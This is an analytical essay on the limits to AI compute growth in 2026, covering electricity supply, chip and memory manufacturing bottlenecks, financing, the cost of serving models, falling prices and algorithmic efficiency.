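Data centres could also use the grid's idle capacity if they cut back when demand peaks. Ostrovsky reports an estimate that the US grid could supply another 76 gigawatts, enough for more than 60 sites the size of Abilene, if data centres cut their annual energy use by 0.25% at those times, the equivalent of shutting down completely for 22 hours a year. Utilities already offer some customers connections that the utility can interrupt when the grid is strained. But few data centres work this way, because training needs steady power and pausing thousands of chips at short notice is technically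 difficult.

Companies can also spread a training run over several sites, so that no single grid has to supply all of it. A 10-gigawatt run would need more power than the largest US power plant, which has a capacity of about 7 gigawatts, can supply. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt run spread over a dozen sites. It would use about 3.7 million chips and perform 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days, a hundred times the training compute of Grok 4, the largest run at the time. Google has already trained its Gemini models in several metropolitan areas at once. But spreading out a run does not reduce the electricity it needs, and it requires fast fibre-optic links between the sites. Epoch AI expects developers to build sites of several gigawatts before they rely on this method.

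Few other countries have grids large enough for AI on this scale. Epoch AI (2025) calculated that thirty gigawatts is about 5% of the average load on the US grid and 2.5% of China's, but 90% of the UK's. The Persian Gulf states have attracted investment in data centres, but Epoch AI warned in April 2026 that the war in Iran could disrupt this investment.

China has the electricity but lacks the best chips, so it gets less computing from each watt. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, uses 170 megawatts to provide as much computing as 81,000 H100s. That is 2,100 watts per H100-equivalent, compared with about 810 at Abilene.

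### Why delay matters more than price

Electricity is a small part of the cost of a whole data centre, as it is for a single H100. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre costs about $30 billion per gigawatt of total power, with roughly two thirds going to chips, servers and networks. The table shows the yearly costs of a one-gigawatt site based on this estimate, assuming that the hardware lasts five years, the buildings last 15, the site uses 70% of its capacity, and electricity costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

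| Item | Upfront cost | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, servers and networks | $20.5 billion | $4.1 billion |
| Buildings, land and power equipment | $9.5 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Electricity | | $0.6 billion |
| Total | $30 billion | $5.3 billion |

Electricity makes up about 11% of the site's yearly cost, so doubling its price would raise that cost by only about 11%. The share would be lower if the table included interest and staff.

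Waiting for power is far more expensive. If a finished site has no power for a year, the company loses a fifth of the hardware's useful life, worth $4.1 billion, which would cover the electricity bill for more than six years. So it is usually worth paying double for on-site power if that lets the company open a year earlier. Ordering the chips later would avoid some of the waste, but the company would still lose a year of revenue, and its rivals might get ahead.

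This is why CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* treats "speed-to-power", the time a site needs to get electricity for its chips, as the central principle for understanding the industry's choices. This also explains why expensive electricity has done little to slow AI. In the terms used for brains, an AI company's energy shortage is mostly a lag rather than a budget limit like an ape's.

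A company can shorten its own wait by outbidding others for a turbine, but expanding the total supply takes longer. In 2024 Epoch AI thought that developers could arrange a large expansion of gas or solar power within three to five years of deciding to. It also thought that by 2030 powering the chips for a training run would cost about 40% as much as the chips. By December 2025 its researchers were arguing that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think. The growth of the largest sites since then supports this view, although it doesn't measure how much faster companies would have built if the grid had been ready.

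## Chip manufacturing capacity

Electricity was the most common limit on new AI computing in 2024 and 2025, but chip production became the tighter limit in 2026, according to CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026). When a company expects to wait for electricity, it orders fewer chips. This gives chipmakers less reason to expand, so chips may be scarce by the time the electricity is available.

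### The supply chain

Companies such as Nvidia, Google and Amazon design AI chips but outsource the manufacturing, nearly all of it to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). TechInsights' *The HBM race* says it takes roughly three years to design a chip, three months to make one, and five years to take a chip factory, or fab, from concept to volume production.

TSMC prints circuits onto discs of silicon called wafers. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography. Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines, and one of them weighs 165 tons, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026).

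These and other tools are now scarce themselves. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in June that the company was short of equipment for advanced chips, and the toolmakers blamed a shortage of parts from their own suppliers (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). In December Wei made the same complaint in front of the heads of ASML, Lam Research and Applied Materials (Shilov, 2026, *'Remember his face'*). Wei has an interest in blaming the toolmakers, though. TSMC spent less on new capacity in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, so some of today's shortage comes from its own caution.

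TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced chips. A new chip factory takes two to four years to build, sometimes longer, largely because of its clean rooms, where a single speck of dust can ruin a chip. In the meantime, TSMC can only increase output by using its existing factories more heavily. Its 3-nanometre lines, which make the newest AI chips, ran at about 70% of capacity in early 2025 and have run near or above 100% since late 2025, partly because TSMC has put off maintenance. Customers have already booked its next-generation 2-nanometre production through 2028.

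A processor also needs memory that can feed it data quickly. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked layers of DRAM, the working memory in phones and computers. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the US make nearly all of it. A gigabyte of HBM takes three to four times as much wafer area as a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM. Nvidia's B300 chip carries 288 gigabytes, so its memory takes as much wafer area as the DRAM for 54 to 72 laptops with 16 gigabytes each. More memory fabs are coming, but Micron doesn't expect to open its two new ones in Idaho before 2027, according to CSIS's *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*.

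The next step is advanced packaging, in which TSMC mounts the processor and the HBM side by side on a thin layer of silicon with dense wiring. This happens about eight weeks after TSMC has made the processor and about eight weeks before the finished chip ships. Packaging capacity can grow much faster than wafer production. Epoch AI cites industry estimates that packaging capacity rose from about 14,500 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 at the end of 2025, nearly a fivefold increase.

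Finally, manufacturers build the chips into servers, together with ordinary processors, DRAM and flash storage. AI demand has made these parts scarcer too. Flash prices rose by more than 300% in 2025. Meta decided to keep some older data centres running longer because it couldn't get new servers fast enough. CNAS also expects shortages of ordinary processors, which AI agents need for tasks such as browsing the web.

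### More chips and better chips

AI chips vary widely in speed, so Epoch AI measures computing power in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the peak rate at which an Nvidia H100 performs 8-bit arithmetic. Google's TPU v7 is about 2.3 times as fast, so each one counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents. Chip companies seldom publish exact sales, and most estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* have a 90% confidence interval whose upper end is about twice its lower end. The growth rates below are therefore approximate.

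| Measure | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5-fold | 9 months |
| Computing power of the largest single site | 3.3-fold | 7 months |
| Electrical power of the largest single site | 2.3-fold | 10 months |
| Performance of a single chip | 1.6-fold | 18 months |
| Performance per dollar | 1.3-fold | 30 months |

If performance per chip has kept growing at its long-run rate of 1.6-fold a year for chips sold since 2024, the number of chips must be growing by 2.5 / 1.6, or nearly 1.6-fold a year. More chips and better chips would then contribute about equally to the 2.5-fold annual growth in total computing power.

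How much growth comes from making more chips, rather than more powerful ones, can change a lot from one quarter to the next. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped roughly 800,000 chips in the third quarter of 2026, about 65% more than in the second. The total computing power of those shipments doubled to two million H100-equivalents, so the average TPU was about 21% more powerful. Most of the growth therefore came from making more chips.

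Manufacturing limits also apply to better chips, which often contain more of the scarce parts. Nvidia's B300 has about twice as much high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as the older H200, so the same supply of HBM is enough for only about half as many chips. Lowering the precision of a chip's arithmetic has been one of the easier ways to improve performance, since halving the precision roughly doubles the speed. But common number formats have already shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, which leaves little room for further cuts.

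The two growth rates for the largest site differ because energy efficiency has improved. Dividing 3.3 by 2.3 gives about 1.4, which matches the 40% a year improvement in the efficiency of leading chips.

The computing capacity of the largest single site rose from 100,000 H100-equivalents at Colossus 1 in September 2024 to 1.1 million at Colossus 2 in July 2026, according to Epoch AI. The largest planned site it lists is Meta's Hyperion, with 3.7 million in January 2028. If nobody builds a bigger one by then, the doubling time will lengthen to about ten months. This is only weak evidence of a slowdown, because companies may still announce or enlarge other sites.

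Growth in total chip sales has already slowed once. Epoch AI found that the computing power added each quarter grew about sixfold a year in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, but has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may reflect a pause before Nvidia's new Rubin chips, which had not contributed to its reported sales by July 2026.

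### Which stage limits production in 2026

The stage of chip production that most limits output has changed several times. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) identifies packaging as the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025. As TSMC expanded packaging, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) became the main bottleneck. In 2025 the four largest US designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's packaging capacity and HBM, but only about 12% of its advanced processor wafers.

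A chip designer can get more of a widely used input by outbidding other industries. For years, AI companies did this with wafers that would otherwise have gone into smartphones. They can't do it with high-bandwidth memory (HBM) because almost nobody else buys it, so they have to wait for memory makers to convert DRAM lines or build new ones.

Wafers are now scarcer than the 12% figure implies. AI chips are moving to the 3-nanometre lines, which are already full, and long contracts commit much of the capacity. TSMC also reserves some of it for steady customers such as Apple, even at lower prices, in case AI demand falls. In November 2025 Wei said advanced capacity was "not enough, not enough, still not enough" and put demand at about three times what TSMC could produce. In January 2026 he said TSMC's wafers were the bottleneck.

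Others have identified different bottlenecks. In March 2026 Brad Lightcap, then OpenAI's chief operating officer, said memory was the bottleneck. Analysts cut their forecast of Google's 2026 chip production from four million to three million, reportedly because of limited packaging capacity. These accounts can all be true, because the shortage a company hits first depends on which supplies and capacity it reserved.

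For the industry as a whole, I think memory is the strongest candidate for the main bottleneck. All three makers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) have effectively sold out of it, and Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027. The price of some DRAM rose by more than 600% in 2025. According to CSIS, data centres will take an estimated 50 to 70% of all memory chips produced in 2026. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) describes the resulting shortages spreading across industries. Dell, for example, expected to raise the price of its computers by 15 to 20%. HBM also matters because how quickly a chip moves data through memory strongly affects how fast it can serve a model.

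More HBM alone wouldn't raise output for long, though, because 3-nanometre wafer production is already at its limit.

### Why memory makers hesitate to build

Despite such high prices, memory makers are not expanding as fast as they could, because many of their former competitors went bankrupt in the gluts that followed earlier shortages. More than 20 companies made significant amounts of memory in the 1990s, compared with three main ones today.

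The gluts happen because demand can change in months, while a fab takes years to build. When prices rise, every maker starts building new fabs. They open at about the same time, often after demand has weakened, and prices collapse. The makers still have to pay for the fabs, so they may lose money on every chip they sell.

Customers contribute to overcapacity in chip manufacturing by ordering more than they need. Suppose three customers each need 100 units but expect to receive only part of any order, so each asks for 150. Manufacturers see demand for 450 units and build capacity to match. Once supplies are plentiful, customers cancel the extra orders and a third of the capacity stands idle. Something similar happened after the COVID-19 pandemic, when buyers placed duplicate orders for chips and manufacturers expanded too much.

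Memory makers were losing money in 2023 and cut their investment in new fabs that year and the next, just as AI demand was taking off. They are now investing more, and Samsung and SK Hynix plan to spend over $500 billion on new plants in South Korea. But IDC (2026), a market research firm, finds that the major producers are still deliberately holding back and putting profitability ahead of volume.

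Forecasts for when the memory shortage will end vary widely. Intel's chief executive expects no relief until 2028, while the head of SK Hynix says it could last until 2030. The 2030 date deserves some scepticism, because SK Hynix makes memory, and customers who expect a long shortage will sign longer contracts at higher prices. Some investors fear oversupply instead. Wang (2026), in *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand*, reports that this risk stalled a rally in memory companies' shares in July. Bryant (2026), in *Micron’s massive profits are a guarantee of trouble*, likewise treats the industry's record profits as a warning sign.

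A memory glut would hurt manufacturers but help AI companies, which could buy cheap memory while the glut lasted. It would also make another shortage more likely, because manufacturers would cut investment again.

### Paying for more computing

Even if factories could make enough chips, companies would still need the money to buy them. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle planned to spend almost $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, most of it on AI. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) notes that some of this goes on leases and power contracts for future sites, and that even this much spending isn't buying enough computing to meet demand.

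AI developers' own spending has grown even faster. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of almost $40 billion a year, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*. These sums overlap with the cloud companies' $700 billion, because AI developers rent much of their computing from those companies.

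It is possible to estimate roughly what continued growth would cost by 2030:

1. If the computing power sold keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, it will be about 39 times as high in 2030 as in 2026.
2. If performance per dollar keeps doubling every 2.5 years, each dollar will buy about three times as much.
3. Spending therefore has to rise about 13-fold, from $700 billion to about $9 trillion a year.

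Nine trillion dollars is more than a quarter of current US GDP. This estimate assumes that buildings and power equipment get cheaper at the same rate as chips, and it counts all of today's $700 billion as spending on AI. If only half of the $700 billion were for AI, the 2030 figure would still be about $4.5 trillion.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projected from past growth that the leading AI supercomputer of 2030 would contain two million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts of power.

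I doubt that spending will reach $9 trillion a year by 2030 unless AI greatly increases economic output. But computing power would keep growing even if spending stopped rising. At a constant $700 billion a year, better chips alone would raise the amount of computing bought by about 32% a year, so it would double every two and a half years instead of every nine months.

Cost estimates for a one-gigawatt site imply that every $30 billion of construction adds about $5.3 billion a year in costs. At that rate, $700 billion of construction adds about $124 billion a year, excluding interest and staff, and the next year's construction adds more. If AI revenue from customers doesn't grow to match, the companies' other businesses or investors have to cover the difference.

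At first, the largest cloud companies could pay for construction from their other profits. That is getting harder. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, their combined capital spending was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they have to draw on savings, borrow or raise money from investors, so a loss of confidence could slow construction even if demand for AI kept growing.

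Revenue growth has so far given investors some reason for confidence. Anthropic's revenue reached a rate of $30 billion a year in April 2026, up from $9 billion four months earlier. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's expansion that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit. But one fast-growing company is limited evidence about the rest of the industry, and even Anthropic needed its revenue to rise above the April rate to cover its third-quarter computing bill.

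AI developers can also increase their computing for a while by taking a larger share of existing supply. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20 to 30% of the world's AI computing in 2025. If their computing grew fourfold a year while total supply grew 2.5-fold, they would need all of it within about three years. After that, their computing could grow only as fast as total supply. Epoch AI argues that making total supply grow faster would require dramatic economic changes, since AI capital spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

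### How scarcity attracts new supply

High prices encourage large customers to design their own chips, as Google has done with its TPUs and Amazon with its Trainium chips. According to Epoch AI, in late 2025 Amazon's Trainium2 provided about 4.4 times as much computing per dollar as Nvidia's H100 and H200, and Google's TPU v6e provided about 5.9 times as much. Nvidia's newer GB300 provided 2.3 times as much.

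Part of this advantage comes from how Epoch AI counts costs. It uses the price customers pay for Nvidia's chips, which includes Nvidia's profit, but for Google's chips it uses what Google pays its suppliers, which excludes the cost of Google's own design work. Google still saves money by not paying Nvidia's profit.

Google's chips ease the budget limit more than the production limit, because they need the same TSMC wafers, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and packaging as Nvidia's. If Google takes a larger share of TSMC's capacity, less is left for Nvidia, so the shift adds to the world's computing power only if Google's chips deliver more of it per wafer or per gigabyte of memory.

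*TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain* (Chen, 2026) reports that some of the excess demand is moving to rival chipmakers and to firms that package and test chips. Customers have also offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, including the EUV machines. These offers address the memory makers' fear of a glut, because the customer bears much of the loss if demand falls. Elon Musk wants to build his own fabs.

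Even with heavy investment, a working fab takes more than a year to build. TSMC is investing $165 billion in Arizona, where one fab already makes 4-nanometre chips and five more are planned. By March 2026, customers had reportedly booked all the capacity of the fourth fab, before its construction had begun.

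## The cost of serving models to users

A developer can have enough chips to train a model but too few to serve everyone who wants to use it, because the computation needed for serving grows with the number of requests. Lennart Heim, who cofounded Epoch AI, says in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* that if ten times as many people use AI, and each uses it ten times as heavily, providers need close to 100 times the computing power.

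### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

A model answers a request in two stages. In prefill, it processes the whole prompt at once and stores intermediate results for every token in the KV cache, so that it doesn't have to calculate them again. In decoding, it writes its answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. For every new token, the chips have to fetch the model's parameters from memory again, along with the cached results for all the text so far.

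During prefill, the chips fetch the parameters once and use them on thousands of tokens, so the arithmetic takes most of the time. During decoding for a single user, the chips fetch all the parameters again for each token, so the processors are idle most of the time while data arrives.

Providers reduce this waste by serving many users in a batch. The chips fetch the parameters once and use them to write one token for each user. Users can't share the stored context, because each has a different conversation.

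### A trillion-parameter model on one rack

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works through an example with Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot that anyone can download. It has a trillion parameters but uses only about 32 billion of them for each token. At half a byte each, the parameters take up 500 gigabytes.

The model runs on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. Together they perform 7.2 × 10¹⁷ four-bit operations a second and move 576,000 gigabytes a second to and from memory. Each user sends a prompt of 8,000 tokens and receives an answer of 1,000. The times for each stage are:

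1. **Prefill arithmetic:** Two operations for each of 32 billion parameters, over 8,000 tokens, come to 5.1 × 10¹⁴ operations, or 0.7 milliseconds. Attention, the step that relates each token to earlier ones, raises this to about 1 millisecond per user.
2. **Prefill memory:** Fetching 500 gigabytes takes 0.87 milliseconds for the whole batch. Storing each user's context, about 0.28 gigabytes, adds almost nothing.
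3. **Decoding arithmetic:** Writing 1,000 tokens takes about 0.3 milliseconds per user.
4. **Decoding memory:** Fetching the parameters 1,000 times takes 868 milliseconds for the whole batch. Fetching the stored context 1,000 times adds about 0.5 milliseconds per user.

For a batch of B users, the arithmetic therefore takes 1.3 × B milliseconds and the memory traffic takes 869 + 0.5 × B milliseconds. With a technique called chunked prefill, the processors start on the next batch's prompts while memory is busy with the current batch's answers. The time per batch is then roughly the larger of the two times.

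With the table's figure of 0.3 milliseconds for the decoding arithmetic, the totals are equal at about 1,090 users. Epoch AI puts this point at about 870 because it uses 0.5 milliseconds in its final step, after calculating 0.3 earlier.

| Users in the batch | Time per batch (ms) | Tokens per second, whole rack | Tokens per second, each user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 919 | 109,000 | 1,088 |
| 500 | 1,119 | 447,000 | 894 |
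| 1,090 | 1,417 | 769,000 | 706 |
| 2,180 | 2,834 | 769,000 | 353 |

Increasing the number of users from 100 to 1,090 multiplies the rack's output by seven and slows each user by only about a third. Beyond that point, the rack's arithmetic speed limits its output, so doubling the number of users adds no output and halves each user's speed.

Epoch AI compared its calculations with 111 test runs published by SemiAnalysis and found that the chips in real racks reached about 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated memory speed. Each decoding step also had a fixed delay of about 5 milliseconds, which alone would limit a user to 200 tokens a second if each step produced one token.

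Speculative decoding lets providers get more than one token from each step. A small, fast model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass. This roughly triples decoding speed but doesn't help with prefill, so total output rises by a factor of only 1.6 to 2. Epoch AI estimates that one rack produces about 400,000 tokens a second, after accounting for this technique and the measured inefficiencies.

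The yearly cost of a one-gigawatt site gives a rough idea of what those tokens cost. At 3,000 watts per chip, including servers and cooling, a gigawatt powers about 4,600 racks. If the site costs $5.3 billion a year, each rack costs about $1.1 million a year. A rack in constant use would produce a million output tokens for about 9 cents. Moonshot charges $4.00 for the same number, but that price also has to cover idle time, staff and requests with much longer prompts.

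### How serving limits a model's size

The parameters of a model ten times as large as Kimi K2.6, with ten times as many in use for each token, would take up 5,000 gigabytes. They would still fit in the rack's 13,400 gigabytes of memory, but fetching them at the measured memory speed would take 29 milliseconds. With the 5-millisecond delay added, each user would get about 29 tokens a second, less than the 35 that Epoch AI treats as the slowest acceptable speed.

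Speculative decoding or spreading the model over more racks could bring the speed back above 35. The extra arithmetic is harder to avoid. It would cut the rack's maximum output by a factor of about six if attention took no more work than before, and by a factor of ten if the work for attention grew along with everything else. A company that could serve the smaller model to 100 million people could serve the larger one to only 10 to 17 million with the same chips.

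Kimi K2.6 already uses a design that makes serving cheaper, called a mixture of experts. Its parameters are divided into many groups, and each token passes through only a few of them. This greatly reduces the arithmetic, but it reduces memory traffic much less. In a large batch, different tokens use different groups, so the chips still fetch nearly all of the trillion parameters.

Faster answers also cost more to serve, because a provider can speed up each user's answers by using smaller batches, but each rack then serves fewer people. According to SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, companies including OpenAI are evaluating special systems for uses that need very fast replies, such as an assistant that listens and speaks at the same time.

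### How many tokens the world's chips can produce

By the end of 2025, Nvidia had sold enough GB200 and GB300 chips, both from its Blackwell generation, to fill 48,000 racks. Epoch AI estimated how much output the chips could produce if all of them ran only Kimi K2.6.

| Prompt length (tokens) | Output tokens per second, all racks |
|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion |
| 25,000 | 6 billion |
| 128,000 | 500 million |

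Going from the shortest prompts to the longest, which are 16 times as long, cuts output 40-fold. Attention relates every token to all the earlier ones, so its arithmetic grows with the square of the prompt's length. This matters for coding agents, models that work through long tasks using software tools, because they often have to keep whole files and long histories in their context.

Epoch AI projected that this capacity would grow 3.4-fold a year. Demand seemed to be growing much faster. The number of tokens Google processed had risen about tenfold in a year, and the research firm Exponential View estimated a similar rise across all providers. At those rates, the ratio of demand to supply would nearly triple every year.

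The growth of demand is more alarming than its current level. Exponential View estimates worldwide demand at about 5 billion tokens a second, which probably includes prompt tokens as well as output tokens. With eight prompt tokens for every output token, that is about 570 million output tokens a second, or 3% of what the Blackwell racks could produce with short prompts. Even if demand grew tenfold a year and supply only 3.4-fold, demand would take more than three years to reach capacity.

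Epoch AI also estimated demand if far more people used AI as heavily as staff at large technology companies do. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, which Epoch AI converts to about a million output tokens per person per day. Some Apple engineers may spend up to $300 a day on tokens, enough for 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. The world has about 30 million software engineers, and 47% of developers in a 2025 survey used AI daily. If that share of all engineers matched Meta's or Apple's figures, they would need 200 million to 4 billion output tokens a second. With the longest prompts, the racks could not meet demand across most of that range.

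The top of the range is weak evidence because it comes from treating one rich company's spending limit as the typical use of 14 million people. The tenfold growth rate is also hard to interpret, because nobody outside the companies knows how many of the tokens come from small, cheap models, and price changes affected demand over the same period.

Token counts also exaggerate the growth in computing work when agents become more common. An agent typically works in many turns, each of which sends the whole conversation back to the model. If an agent takes 50 turns and each adds 1,000 tokens, the provider counts about 1.3 million input tokens, although only 50,000 of them are new. The provider can reuse stored results for the other 96%. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) found that coding agents reuse over 95% of their context in practice, and that such long, multi-turn work now makes up most of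 the traffic providers serve.

The supply estimate could be wrong in either direction. It leaves out Google's and Amazon's chips and older Nvidia ones, which together provided about 60% of the world's AI computing power. But it assumes that every Blackwell chip serves users all day, while Heim cites reports that AI developers devote about 60% of their computing to research and development. The best commercial models are also probably larger than Kimi K2.6. OpenAI charged 7.5 times as much per output token for GPT-5.5, and Epoch AI guesses that profit explains only part of the difference.

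### Faster growth in capacity for agents

More recent data suggest that supply is growing faster than Epoch AI projected in May. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* combined chip sales with a new index of how well each chip serves models. The world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold.

Li (2026) explains in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* that the two rates differ because the index also accounts for memory and for communication between chips. A chip with faster memory can produce answers faster even if its arithmetic is no faster.

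If demand keeps growing tenfold a year and capacity 4.6-fold, the ratio of demand to capacity roughly doubles each year instead of tripling. But the 4.6-fold figure comes from a single year, and that growth rate may not last as the industry finishes moving from one generation of chips to the next.

### Usage limits, prices and smaller models

Some companies ran short of serving capacity in 2026 even though the world seemed to have enough overall. In late March, heavy users of Anthropic's Claude reported reaching their five-hour usage limits in 20 minutes. Anthropic told subscribers that their use would count faster against the limits at busy times, and it stopped some outside tools from drawing on flat-rate subscriptions. OpenAI began closing its video generator, Sora, while the number of developers using its coding assistant each week rose to four million.

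Flat-rate subscriptions make such shortages worse. Someone who uses AI ten times as much as another user costs about ten times as much to serve, whereas a heavy email user costs hardly more than a light one. At a fixed $20 a month, the heaviest AI users can easily cost more to serve than they pay. Heim thinks companies have preferred usage limits to higher prices so that everyone keeps some access, though he expects prices to rise eventually.

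Prices have already risen further up the supply chain. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the hourly cost of renting an AI chip rose about 30% in the first months of 2026. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2, more than it spent on computing in all of 2025.

A company could avoid these shortages by reserving far more capacity than it expects to need, but doing so is a big financial risk. Anthropic has committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). That is about 20 years of spending at its rate in the third quarter of 2026. The company has to honour those contracts even though its customers can leave at any time (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*).

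Providers can also serve more users with the same hardware by giving people smaller models. ChatGPT's default setting routes each question to a model, so a question about the weather doesn't go to one that reasons for a long time. Anthropic made the smaller Claude Sonnet its default for some users. Most people may not notice, because many questions don't need the strongest model.

Epoch AI expects a shortage to shift use of the largest models towards work that can justify a high price, such as coding. Some of that work is done inside the AI companies. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* measures how much OpenAI's own researchers use coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay. Use that doubles every month grows about 4,000-fold in a year, so the trend can't continue for long, but it shows how quickly internal demand for chips can compete with demand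 from customers.

A company may therefore find it worthwhile to run a model internally that it could not afford to offer to the public. If a $1,000 run saves a week of a researcher's time, the company gains from it, even though very few subscribers would pay that much. The models on sale would then be a poor guide to the strongest ones in use. But a company might also hold a model back for other reasons, such as safety concerns or unfinished testing, and outsiders can't easily tell which reason applies.

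### Long reasoning

Many models now write out long reasoning before they answer, which often improves results on difficult problems. This reasoning can be much longer than the answer, and the model has to write it one token at a time.

For a model trained on 10 trillion tokens, serving matches the computation used in training after 30 trillion tokens. If the model answers 100 million questions a day, it reaches that point in 600 days when it writes 500 tokens per question and in 15 days when it writes 20,000, not counting the prompts. Users also wait longer for the longer output, since 20,000 tokens at 35 tokens a second take nearly ten minutes.

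Reasoning lets a developer improve a model's answers without training a larger model, but the developer pays for the improvement every time someone asks a question. A limit on serving therefore also affects how capable a model is in practice. When a provider shortens reasoning to save computing, customers get a weaker system under the same name. Several weeks before the March complaints, the head of Anthropic's Claude Code said that the company had lowered a default setting for how the model thinks.

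Agents multiply the cost again because one task can take many rounds of reasoning. Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*, a summary of a conference talk, gives a range of 20 to 100 turns per task. At 2,000 reasoning tokens per turn, one task would use 40,000 to 200,000 tokens.

### Falling prices

These costs are for a given model, but the price of a given level of ability is falling quickly. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest price of reaching fixed scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games. That price fell by an average of 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year.

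In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 75% on a test of PhD-level science questions at about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score at about 0.04 cents per question. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* estimates that the cost of a given level of ability fell about 30-fold in the past year.

Better chips account for little of this decline, since computing performance per dollar grows only about 1.3-fold a year. Most of the decline must come from smaller models that perform as well as older large ones, better serving software and lower profit margins.

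The price of a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, at a rate equivalent to 75-fold a year, and two years later the rate is 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new ability before competitors catch up. If so, some of the early fall in price reflects shrinking profits rather than lower serving costs.

Test questions are also easier to price than real work. One reader of the article argued that the cost of a finished task would fall more slowly, because it includes failed attempts and the time people spend checking the result. Another suspected that investors were subsidising the prices. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026, which is some evidence against that for at least one company.

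Even if costs fall only half as fast as Roodman and Bye estimate, the decline would quickly change who can afford a given ability. At their average rate, a task that costs $100 today would cost about $8 in a year and 60 cents in two. At half that rate, a 6.5-fold decline each year, it would cost about $15 in a year and $2.40 in two. A shortage of serving capacity is therefore unlikely to keep any particular ability expensive for long.

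Cheaper AI hasn't reduced total spending. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that spending on computing is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. When the price falls, people give AI longer tasks, use it for things that were too expensive before, and switch to stronger models. The newest models can therefore stay scarce even as the price of last year's level of ability falls almost to zero.

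*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) uses forecasts of memory shipments to estimate how many AI agents the chips produced over the next two years could run. The estimate is tens to hundreds of millions of agents using today's most capable models, or billions using cheaper ones. Delays in building data centres could postpone some of that capacity, and future models may need more computing per agent. But even the lower figures would let AI agents work more hours than all of today's US knowledge workers combined.

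## Better algorithms and the length of a delay

A company that stopped buying chips could still train a better model next year by using better methods and data on its existing hardware. If algorithmic efficiency rises sixfold a year, then a year from now the same cluster could do the work of six clusters using today's methods, after two years the work of 36, and after three the work of 216. So the delay that a shortage of chips or power can cause depends on how fast efficiency rises, and on whether it would keep rising at that rate if hardware stopped growing.

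### Estimates of algorithmic progress

To measure a gain in efficiency, researchers need to compare the compute that went into models of equal ability from different years. Equal ability is hard to establish because tests go out of date. New models get nearly everything right on old tests, and the tests that replace them are so hard that old models score close to zero.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) solves this by placing models and tests on a single scale. Epoch AI uses the same approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. It relies on item response theory, which *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes as a way to estimate a model's ability from whichever tests it happens to have taken. In a simple version of the theory:

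Expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's ability, D is the test's difficulty and a is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. A model scores 50% when its ability equals the test's difficulty, and 88% when a(C − D) is 2. The abilities of two models can be compared even if they never took the same test, as long as other models and tests link them.

Ho and colleagues used this scale to estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls about sixfold each year. That is below Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold but within its range of twofold to fiftyfold. Most AI companies keep their training compute secret, so outsiders have to guess it, which weakens any such estimate.

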